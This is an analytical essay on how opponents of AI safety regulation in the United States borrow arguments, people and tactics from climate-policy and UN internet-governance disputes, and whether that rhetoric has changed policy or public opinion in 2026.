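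The captions combine the UN's scientific panel and a treaty with China, which are very different things. Nobody elects the panel, so a viewer can reasonably ask whom its members answer to. The treaty would be an agreement between two governments, and the US Constitution would require two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. Three days earlier, Kornick (2026) had reported in *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* that Amodei wanted something like the arms-limitation talks of the Cold War. Ronald Reagan signed one such treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, and few people would accuse him of destroying democracy.

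The label "global elites" had also appeared earlier in the AI debate. MRC Free Speech America used it in a February 2025 headline to describe the audience Vance lectured in Paris, many of whom were elected leaders. The label has no special connection with the internet disputes, in which critics mostly warned about the UN and specific foreign governments. American populists apply it to bankers, climate negotiators and health officials, so its use on Ingraham's programme is weak evidence of borrowing from any particular campaign.

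As for Sacks's point about China, if American companies kept an agreement that Chinese companies secretly broke, the United States would lose its lead and the world would be no safer. Bengio raised the same problem at the Security Council, saying that countries might not trust each other and that any agreement would have to be verifiable, as with nuclear weapons. He described work on software and hardware that could make verification possible. Until such tools exist, sceptics have good reason to doubt a treaty, but not to oppose talks about one.

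### How supporters of international rules reply

Their simplest answer is that some risks cross borders regardless of the law. A pathogen designed with AI in one country can infect people in another, and a swarm of hacking agents can attack computers abroad. Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI creates an interdependence requiring "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Guterres pointed out that governments had already agreed on international rules for aviation safety and nuclear arms.

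They also dispute who is threatening whose sovereignty. Bengio warned the Security Council against ceding "our collective human and national sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy". For most countries, the important decisions about AI are already made abroad, in California or Beijing. Somalia's president spoke of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise treats the concentration of chips and computing power in the United States and China as the problem that brought many governments to Geneva.

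Tech Policy Press describes the 2025 resolution as the first collective attempt to put AI governance in a forum where every country has a voice. The first full meeting of the Dialogue, in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The American government, which had called the forum an overreach, sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about economic growth and liberty. Attending did not reduce the government's power over its own companies.

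A voice at a two-day meeting does not guarantee influence, however. Kratsios offered developing countries financing and equipment, which the Dialogue cannot supply, and their governments might reasonably want both that support and a voice at the meeting.

### Better reasons to doubt the UN

Someone can doubt that the UN is the right place to govern AI without believing in a power grab, for example because the UN may be too slow. The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams. The panel's first report estimated that the software tasks AI agents can handle double roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, the agents' capacity grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel also plans shorter briefs on particular subjects, which may help a little.

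Another is the panel's independence. Governments can nominate candidates, which may lead to disputes like Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements. In July 2026 Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. CSIS adds that many governments want states to shape the panel, while Western governments generally prefer independent experts, and that undemocratic governments could benefit if states gain that influence. McDowell's worry about who holds the votes is therefore fair in this case, although the votes currently decide very little.

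People who fear a catastrophe have different reasons to be disappointed. The General Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies, although some of the gravest dangers are military. When the organisers of the Geneva meeting asked governments and outside groups to rank their priorities, governments put building up their own AI capacity first, while most of the outside groups put safety first. A forum run by governments may therefore do more to spread AI than to make it safer. The UN's work also partly duplicates an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio already chairs, which is backed by 30 countries.

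Another objection is that the UN lacks power over AI. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and CSIS concludes that meaningful global rules are difficult without the leading country. CSIS is right, but American officials cannot cite that difficulty as an independent reason to stay away, because their own refusal to take part causes much of it. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues describe agreed that American participation would improve the prospects of any international forum. One of them thought the UN could at best coordinate the work of existing institutions, without writing new rules of its own.

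## Which people, organisations and tactics appear in more than one campaign?

Ted Cruz is a much clearer link between the campaigns than Kratsios. Cruz held a Senate hearing to challenge mainstream climate science in 2015, led the campaign against the internet handover in 2016, and accused foreign organisations of shaping American AI policy in 2024. Few others were prominent in all three disputes, and some of those few took an unexpected side on AI.

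A dash in the table means that the actor played no prominent part.

| Actor | Climate policy | The UN and internet names, 2012–16 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | Dismissed mainstream climate science as dogma | Led the Senate campaign against the 2016 handover | Opposes most regulation; calls the risk frightening but distrusts the companies |
| Donald Trump | Twice ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement | Opposed the 2016 handover | Calls the fear of AI a hoax |
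| Marsha Blackburn | Disputed that scientists agree about climate change | Warned in 2012 of lost sovereignty | Helped defeat a ban on state AI laws |
| Marco Rubio | Doubted in 2014 that people were changing the climate dramatically | Co-sponsored the 2012 Senate resolution | Secretary of state when the US voted against the UN's AI panel |
| Scott Pruitt | Sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then ran it | Joined the 2016 lawsuit as Oklahoma's attorney general | – |
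| Heritage Foundation | Opposed Kyoto and later agreements | Opposed UN control in 2012 and the 2016 timetable | Wary of the large technology companies |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Opposed Kyoto; collected failed forecasts | – | Opposes new AI regulation |
| Adam Thierer | – | Worked at the Mercatus Center when colleagues there opened WCITLeaks | Calls the fear of AI a technopanic |
| Eli Dourado | – | Co-founded WCITLeaks | Worked for the Abundance Institute, which opposes strict AI rules |
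| NetChoice and CCIA (trade groups) | – | Supported the 2016 handover | Oppose many state AI laws |
| Google | Supports climate policy, but has funded some of its opponents | Opposed the Dubai proposals; supported the handover | Builds AI; the head of its AI unit wanted a body like the IPCC |
| Watts Up With That? | Climate-sceptic site | – | Mocks the warnings and defends data centres |
| John Birch Society | Campaigned against Agenda 21 | Warned of a UN-run internet | Its magazine asks whether the warnings are a scheme for control |

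### Ted Cruz

On 8 December 2015, while governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement, Cruz held a hearing called "Data or Dogma?" Eos reported that he taunted "global warming alarmists" and said there had been no significant warming for 18 years. One of the scientists who testified disputed the claim about warming. Cruz was relying on satellite data that began near 1998, an unusually hot year. Ambrose (2016), in *Senator Ted Cruz Convenes Contentious Hearing on Climate Science*, thought Cruz had probably timed the hearing to coincide with the talks.

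The following July, at a Heritage Foundation event, Cruz said the internet handover was probably illegal without Congress's authorisation, according to CircleID. Eight years later he made a similar complaint about AI in a letter to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, dated 21 November 2024 and published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The letter was about a conference in San Francisco that week. Its hosts were Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit.

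Cruz wrote that believers in AI risk wanted standards that would "empower unelected bureaucrats" to oversee developers and censor what AI produced. He accused the Biden administration of making AI agreements with Britain and the European Union without direction from Congress. He also asked whether the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people doing political work in the United States for foreign principals to disclose it.

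Some of this was reasonable. The administration had signed an international treaty on AI but had not sent it to the Senate, and the foreign agents law is broad enough that a foreign charity lobbying in Washington might have to register. But Cruz called the institute Britain's "AI regulator" when it had no power to regulate anyone. His evidence against the Centre was mainly its British base, its foreign directors and its research with the institute, none of which showed that the British government was directing its work. He also described the supposed dangers as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, but the scientific report he cited, led by Yoshua Bengio, also discussed biological weapons and loss of control.

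Cruz's letter has more in common with his case against ICANN than with the usual attack on "doomers". In both, he warned that foreign governments would censor Americans through an arrangement Congress had not approved. This is strong evidence of continuity, but Cruz may not have consciously reused anything, because a senator who distrusts foreign regulators and values Congress's powers would probably object to both arrangements.

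His answer to the September 2026 warnings was more mixed, combining alarm about AI with suspicion of large companies, and he could sincerely believe both. He called the risk "scary as hell", appeared on the television programme *The View* and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he complained in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026) of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from competitors.

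Other Republicans told Raw Story much the same. Senator Rick Scott said that businesses that had asked him for regulation when he was governor of Florida wanted less competition. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products, but also wanted their engineers to concentrate on safety. In October Senator Bernie Moreno used a label from the earlier climate campaigns, accusing Amodei of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

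### Think tanks and trade groups

Several organisations that now oppose AI rules disagreed with Cruz about the handover in 2016. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) signed the court brief, published by the Internet Society, that supported the handover. The signatories called the states' lawsuit a "pretextual substitute" for failed political challenges. In 2024 both trade groups opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and in 2025 NetChoice supported the moratorium on state AI laws that Cruz was promoting in the Senate.

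The trade groups' members wanted a stable system of internet names in 2016 and now want fewer restrictions on their AI products, so the groups may not have changed their principles. But their record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single anti-regulation movement moved from climate to the internet and then to AI.

Adam Thierer's present employer, the R Street Institute, fits it even less well. Thierer is one of the best-known users of the technopanic argument, but R Street's founders broke with the climate countermovement because of its scare tactics. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a leading climate-sceptic group, put up a billboard near Chicago that associated belief in global warming with the Unabomber, a murderer who had sent bombs through the post. Heartland staff who worked on insurance policy left over the billboard and founded R Street, which accepts climate science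 and has supported a carbon tax.

Eli Dourado links the internet and AI disputes more directly. He started WCITLeaks with Jerry Brito while both were at the Mercatus Center, and later became chief economist of the Abundance Institute, whose staff argued against SB 1047. Americans for Limited Government, which campaigned hard against the handover, seems to have been much less visible on AI.

Google's position on international bodies depended on the kind of body. It campaigned against the Dubai proposals in 2012, but in October 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI unit, told The Guardian that oversight of AI could start with "something like the IPCC". Slashdot quotes him as saying that the world took too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. The IPCC cannot make rules, so someone could support a similar body for AI and still oppose giving the ITU power over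 the internet.

### Climate-sceptic and anti-UN media

Watts Up With That?, which the former television weatherman Anthony Watts founded in 2006, published defences of AI before the September warnings. In June 2026 Eric Worrall, a regular contributor, brought AI into the site's long fight over renewable power in *Why Artificial Intelligence will Win the Green Energy War* (Worrall, 2026). A guest writer followed in July with *AI Data Centers Are the Heroes, Not the Villains* (2026). The site's interest had a practical basis, since data centres use a lot of electricity at all hours and people who defend coal and gas power stations could be expected to welcome them.

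On 6 September, two days before Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, Worrall (2026) wrote about the motives behind the warnings in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*. The title comes from a claim by Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who makes popular science videos. Hossenfelder is not a climate sceptic, and told viewers in 2024 that she had become worried about climate change.

*Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (Worrall, 2026) appeared five days later. The title may be a play on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the climate sceptics' best-known critics, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In it, they accused a small group of scientists of spreading doubt about tobacco and global warming.

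Worrall's arguments were about AI and owed little to the climate dispute. He wrote that nobody needs AI to make a devastating virus, because Australian researchers published a method in 2001. They had altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. But using a published method still takes skill, and AI might supply some of that skill. Worrall also used his experience of 3D printing and machining to ridicule the idea of AI copying itself. The AI revolution, he wrote, would be over when a small cutting tool snapped and the postal service refused to deliver another. That is a fair objection to a forecast of self-building robot factories, but it does not apply to the kind of spread Amodei feared, in which software copies itself onto other people's computers.

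The site then published a steady series of articles. In *Pumpkin Spice and the AI Apocalypse* (2026), a guest writer mocked the Anthropic warnings as a "seasonal ritual" of the American autumn. In *The Absurdity of calls to "Pace" Artificial Intelligence* (Worrall, 2026), Worrall mentioned three of his own AI projects and asked which he should slow down. Another guest argued in *We must embrace AI and data centers, not pause them* (2026) that Americans need "good-guy AI to combat bad-guy AI". On 26 October, *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare is driven by a charity movement* (2026) combined the accusations about money and world government, calling it "crazy" to fund a push for global governance of AI.

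But *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a guest article the site published on 4 December, argues that national interests lead governments to go beyond the scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". It repeats the usual sceptical claim that governments exaggerate climate change but says they play down the danger of AI, whereas Trump had treated both fears as the work of the same people.

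Climate sceptics had complained about AI before, for a different reason. Haugen (2024), writing on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, objected that chatbots stifled debate by repeating the scientific consensus on climate as "incontrovertible truth". Haugen thought powerful institutions had shaped that consensus.

The New American, the John Birch Society's magazine, had long campaigned against the UN before it took up AI. The society has wanted the United States to leave the UN since around 1959, and it helped make Agenda 21 notorious. On 14 September, Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the AI warnings were "an excuse for global control". The magazine has made that charge about many other subjects, so its appearance here needs no special explanation.

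Other outlets also took part in more than one dispute. Legal Insurrection published Eastman's comparison of the two supposed hoaxes, and its earlier article *Senate Hearing Reveals CCP-Linked Organization’s Influence on Climate Lawfare* (2025) described some research funded by environmental donors as "climate-cult research". Four days before Eastman's article, Stauffer (2026) asked on the same site, in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, whether the AI warnings were publicity for new regulation. The British magazine spiked (2023) had made the climate comparison almost three years earlier, complaining that mocking "Terminator AI hysteria" could now damage a career as much as questioning "existential" climate change.

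These general political outlets comment on most disputes, so they are weaker evidence of transfer than a specialist climate site. People outside climate scepticism also commonly suspected that someone had organised the panic about AI. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) excerpts an Issues & Insights editorial, which argued that such a sudden panic "can't be organic". The editorial also listed similar warnings from 2014 and 2023, which makes the panic look less sudden.

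The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also thought Coxon had help. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he claimed that Coxon had belonged to an organised network of AI doomers before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the network had helped to plan the announcement. But he thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt, a point that most political versions of the charge leave out.

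### Following the money

Opponents of climate policy used the foreign agents law before Cruz applied it to AI. In June 2018 Republican leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, whether its work in China required it to register as a foreign agent. In June 2025, seven months after his AI letter, Cruz made a similar accusation against the climate movement. He chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Enter the Dragon* (2025), on alleged Chinese support for lawsuits against American oil companies.

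At the hearing, Cruz accused environmental groups of waging a "full-spectrum assault" on fossil fuels with Chinese backing, according to E&E News' *Cruz sees Chinese influence in climate lawsuits*. *Scott Walter's Written Testimony to Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (Walter, 2025) praised Cruz's effort. Walter is president of the Capital Research Center, which studies interest groups and their funding. OPB reported the accusation under the headline *Ted Cruz claims without evidence that China is funding U.S. climate lawsuits* (2025).

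In July 2026 six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign money in campaigns about AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Their letter mainly targeted opponents of data centres. It cited an OpenAI report on Chinese-linked influence operations and two reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. Chinese propagandists may well have tried to exploit the dispute, but that would not show that residents who object to a data centre, or researchers who fear superintelligence, take money or instructions from Beijing.

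Critics also trace the domestic money behind AI safety. Much of it comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. In *Doom, Inc*, published by the Canadian business site The Logic, Brownell (2023) described a "well-funded global movement". Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, wrote of "overlapping institutions and fortunes" and compared effective altruists with Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Sankar has a commercial interest, since his company, Palantir, sells AI software. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused the same donors of building a fake grassroots movement to win over conservatives.

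Environmentalists traced the funding of climate sceptics in a similar way. In 2004 Greenpeace opened ExxonSecrets, a website that mapped ExxonMobil's grants to think tanks, and academics such as Robert Brulle later studied the donors in more detail. "Astroturf" was also a common charge against groups funded by the oil industry. Critics of AI safety may have learned the method from the climate movement, though reporters and campaigners trace funding in most disputes.

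The campaigns against climate policy and AI rules have mostly different donors. Oil and coal companies and conservative foundations paid for much of the campaign against climate policy, while technology investors and executives are paying for much of the one against AI rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million.

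Some of the overlap comes from general free-market institutions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute works on both climate and technology, and The Guardian reported in 2019 that Google had contributed to it. Google replied that supporting an organisation did not mean endorsing its whole agenda. The Mercatus Center has long received money from foundations connected with Charles Koch, whose family business is in oil and chemicals. A Koch foundation gave spiked's American arm about $300,000 between 2016 and 2018 for events on free speech. None of these gifts shows that a donor to climate opposition paid for a campaign against AI safety.

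Oil companies have a new commercial interest in AI. ExxonMobil and Chevron have both announced plans to supply gas-fired power to data centres. That gives them a reason to oppose limits on construction, but less reason to care about safety tests on AI models.

A complete account is impossible because many donors to the climate organisations are anonymous. Federal political committees must name their donors, but non-profits allied with them often do not have to. The campaigns could therefore share donors who do not appear in any public record.

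### Which tactics moved to AI?

Members of Congress used **spending conditions** in all three disputes. In 1998 Congress barred the EPA from using its budget to carry out the Kyoto Protocol before the Senate had ratified it, and Joe Knollenberg, a Michigan Republican, became closely identified with the ban. Congress later used the same method to delay the internet handover. In 2025 Cruz proposed a plan that would have put some federal broadband funds at risk for states that regulated AI. NTIA, which once held the ICANN contract, distributes those funds.

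**State lawsuits** targeted both climate policy and the internet handover, though not in the same form. Texas, Arizona and Oklahoma were among the 27 states that challenged President Obama's power-plant rule in 2015, and were three of the four that tried to block the handover in September 2016. The Supreme Court's suspension of the rule in early 2016 may have encouraged the second lawsuit. Pruitt took part in both cases for Oklahoma, then became head of the EPA in 2017 and proposed to repeal the rule.

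On AI, by contrast, states have been defending their power to regulate. In May 2025 attorneys general from 40 states and territories, including Republicans, opposed the proposed moratorium. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Republicans who had cited states' rights against the federal government now had to decide whether those rights included regulating AI.

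**Congressional resolutions** have been less useful to opponents of AI rules than to the earlier campaigns. Byrd-Hagel and the 2012 internet resolution both passed without opposition. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a defeat for opponents of AI rules. American officials have opposed the UN's AI bodies mainly through speeches and votes in New York.

Opponents of new rules used **petitions** in both earlier campaigns. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine began a petition against Kyoto that eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, few of them from climate scientists. Google made its own public appeal in 2012. The best-known petitions about AI, including the extinction statement of 2023 and the employees' letter of July 2026, have instead come from people who want more caution.

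**Leaks** have mattered less in the attacks on AI safety than in the campaign against the ITU. The resolutions that created the UN's AI bodies are public, unlike the ITU's 2012 drafts. A draft of Trump's order against state AI laws leaked in November 2025, but the leak mainly helped the order's critics prepare.

**Election spending** was a large part of the climate campaign but not of the internet ones. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had accepted climate science and proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010. Many Republicans took his defeat as a warning, although his vote for the 2008 bank rescue had also hurt him with primary voters. In the AI campaign, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress, as its first target. AI companies are spending on both sides. In February 2026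 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

### People who changed sides

Marsha Blackburn opposed the Dubai proposals and, two years later, disputed the consensus on climate change in a television debate. But in 2025 she abandoned a compromise with Cruz on the AI moratorium and helped to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. She feared it would weaken protections for children and laws like Tennessee's, which protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Her worry was about immediate harms to people at home, so it doesn't show that she supports international rules or believes AI could cause human extinction.

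As White House chief strategist in 2017, Steve Bannon pressed Trump to leave the Paris Agreement. The broadcaster Glenn Beck put his name to *Agenda 21*, a 2012 novel about life after the UN plan of the same name has destroyed American freedom. But in October 2025 both men signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

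The British writer Sean Thomas made a similar distinction in *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, published in The Spectator. He was plainly tired of hearing about the "climate emergency" and thought AI was the greater threat.

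## Has the borrowed rhetoric changed policy or public opinion?

A slogan can pass from one campaign to another without changing anybody's mind. The attacks on AI safety have had an effect only if they changed some decision or opinion. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the attacks, so the evidence has to be indirect. For example, a memo might show that officials dropped a planned rule because the White House had mocked it, or voters who heard Trump call the danger a hoax might become less worried than similar voters who didn't hear it.

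Timing alone is weak evidence that rhetoric changed policy, because politicians often decide on a policy first and find arguments for it afterwards. For example, when Kratsios spoke to the Security Council in September 2025, he was defending a policy that already existed, so his speech can't have caused it. CSIS traces the administration's objections back to its AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, in which it complained that international bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". Older arguments about sovereignty may have influenced whoever wrote the plan, but the order of events doesn't show that they did.

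Some effects would leave no written record. For example, an official might never propose a safety rule for fear that colleagues would laugh at them as a "doomer".

### What the administration said and did

The administration's actions have often differed from its words. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement. CSIS took Kratsios's speech that September as a sign that Washington was sceptical even of voluntary agreements. In February 2026 the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance. But the United States also joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, in endorsing the summit's Delhi Declaration.

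Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Paris statement was not binding either. The summits had also changed. Britain's 2023 summit was about the dangers of AI, while India's was closer to a trade show, and its declaration was mainly about spreading AI's benefits. American officials may have signed in New Delhi partly because other governments had moved towards the American position.

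The administration also kept some of the safety work it had inherited. It dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Brookings reports that the centre still convenes an international network of safety institutes. Two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the White House budget office told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

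Rhetoric and policy diverged most in June 2026, the month Sacks called AI "the new climate change". The president issued an order for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

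An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. That was a remarkable amount of power for the government to use when its allies had warned of a "DMV for AI". In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, which left companies less able to find out what they must do than they would be under a licensing law they could read.

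The administration still asked for safety measures after Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), Trump described the accord as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves.

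On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The commitments set no consequences for a company that ignores them, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

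A government that thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to ask for any of this, except perhaps to calm voters, and the accord's lack of penalties fits that explanation. But Sacks had complained that only big laboratories could absorb the costs of audits and risk assessments, and the White House was now asking for audits itself, although only from large companies and without a law.

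In September, the United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI, with a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump had just written that the fear of AI pleased only China. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he didn't say which. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

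### Which rules are missing

None of these measures is a treaty, gives the UN a role or comes from a new act of Congress. The sovereignty argument, which Cruz and McDowell had used about the internet, objects to foreigners making decisions for Americans, so it allows export controls, a national accord and talks between two presidents. The comparison with climate change treats the danger as a hoax, and if it is one, all three are pointless. Since June the administration has acted much more in line with the sovereignty argument than with the climate comparison.

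It is harder to show that the argument caused the policy. The Biden administration was friendlier to international bodies, and CSIS lists its support for a declaration on AI safety at the 2023 British summit, a US-led General Assembly resolution, and a Council of Europe treaty on AI. Only the treaty would have been binding, and Biden never sent it to the Senate. So the United States might have made no binding commitments even under a president who took every warning about AI seriously.

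The rhetoric more plausibly influenced the American vote against the UN panel. The United States could easily have abstained, but its delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty, and a more multilateral administration would probably have voted yes. However, Brookings notes that the administration has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations, so its general dislike of such bodies could explain the vote without any argument specific to AI.

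In the United States, Congress had passed no law regulating AI by early October, and 商傳媒 reported that none was expected before the midterm elections. The rhetoric may have made a federal law less likely, but Congress had not passed one under Biden either, so the inaction is weak evidence that the rhetoric worked. Opponents of AI rules also sought a moratorium on state laws, and they lost heavily in the Senate.

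### Polls before and after the posts

If Trump's posts changed opinion, the most likely sign would be a fall in concern among Republicans. In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, more worried than Democrats. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey that August in which slightly more Republicans than Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. By mid-2025, about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republican concern had fallen nine percentage points since 2023 while Democratic concern had risen, so the parties were already moving in opposite directions more than a year before the posts.

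Three surveys measured public opinion in 2026 before the September dispute. YouGov asked whether people feared that a technology would cause the end of the human race. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern and harm in daily life. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI was for society.

Pollsters returned to the subject the day after Trump's post, when they began an online survey of likely voters and asked whether they put safety or innovation first (*Trump and AI*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) followed within a week. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the pace of development, and Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports the results. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that 商傳媒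 covered and the poll from ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos came in October.

| Source | Dates and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIOD | August 2023, registered voters | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| YouGov | Earlier in 2026, Americans | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
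| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same survey | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 59% | 52% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
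| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| 商傳媒 | Six days ending 5 October 2026, registered voters | The government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% |
| ABC News | Published 21 October 2026 | High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% |

None of these polls can be used to compare the two parties properly before and after 14 September, because the questions differ. The gap between the parties was one point in Wisconsin's July figure and 24 points in YouGov's September figure, but this does not show that the country split in two months. The Wisconsin figure includes people who thought AI only somewhat risky, while YouGov's counts only those who called the risks very serious.

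In Quinnipiac's March survey, the share of Democrats who were "very concerned" about AI was 21 points higher than the share of Republicans. Adding those who were "somewhat concerned" brings the totals to 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, and narrows the gap to 11 points. The same survey can therefore make AI look like either a partisan subject or a shared worry. The 21-point gap is close to the one YouGov found in September, which suggests that much of the difference in intensity existed before Trump mentioned a hoax.

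Quinnipiac asked one question with the same wording before and after the date. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two-point change is within the margin of error. But these figures cover the whole public, so they would have stayed about the same if Republicans had become calmer and Democrats more worried by similar amounts.

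Even accurate polls would not isolate the effect of the posts. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came within six days, so surveys in August and late September would measure the combined effect of the warnings and the denial. If Republican concern rose by five points after Coxon's message and fell by five after Trump's, the polls would show no change.

The September figures do rule out a large, immediate shift in opinion. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and another 42% weren't sure. Most Republicans polled within two days of the posts put safety ahead of innovation. A Politico poll from around the same time found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).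 By early October, a third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or seriously at all.

### How party leaders changed opinion on the climate

The history of climate opinion is a reason for caution about such figures. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

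Political scientists attribute much of this to party cues, which are signals from politicians about what members of a party believe. Few people have time to study the climate, so many adopt the position of leaders they trust. They may also reject a position because leaders they distrust hold it.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of US public concern and compared it with the weather, the economy, scientific information, media coverage and politicians' statements and votes. Politicians' actions and the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no measurable effect on nationwide concern, and media coverage mattered but largely followed the politicians and the economy. However, the study had only 36 quarterly data points, and politicians also respond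 to voters, so it can't prove whether politicians or voters moved first in every case.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters became sceptical about climate change partly because they kept hearing about it from Democrats, and not only because of the conservative campaign of doubt. They analysed politicians' messages in American news coverage of the issue, compared them with public opinion over time and ran a survey experiment. Messages from Democrats in favour of action were more common than sceptical messages from Republicans, and Republican voters seemed to react against the Democrats' messages.

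This makes the likely effect of Trump's posts harder to predict. Some Republicans may follow Trump and stop worrying. Democrats may worry more because Trump told them not to, which would widen the partisan gap even if no Republican changed their mind. And if Bernie Sanders became the best-known advocate of an AI pause, Republicans might turn against the idea whether or not anyone used the word "hoax".

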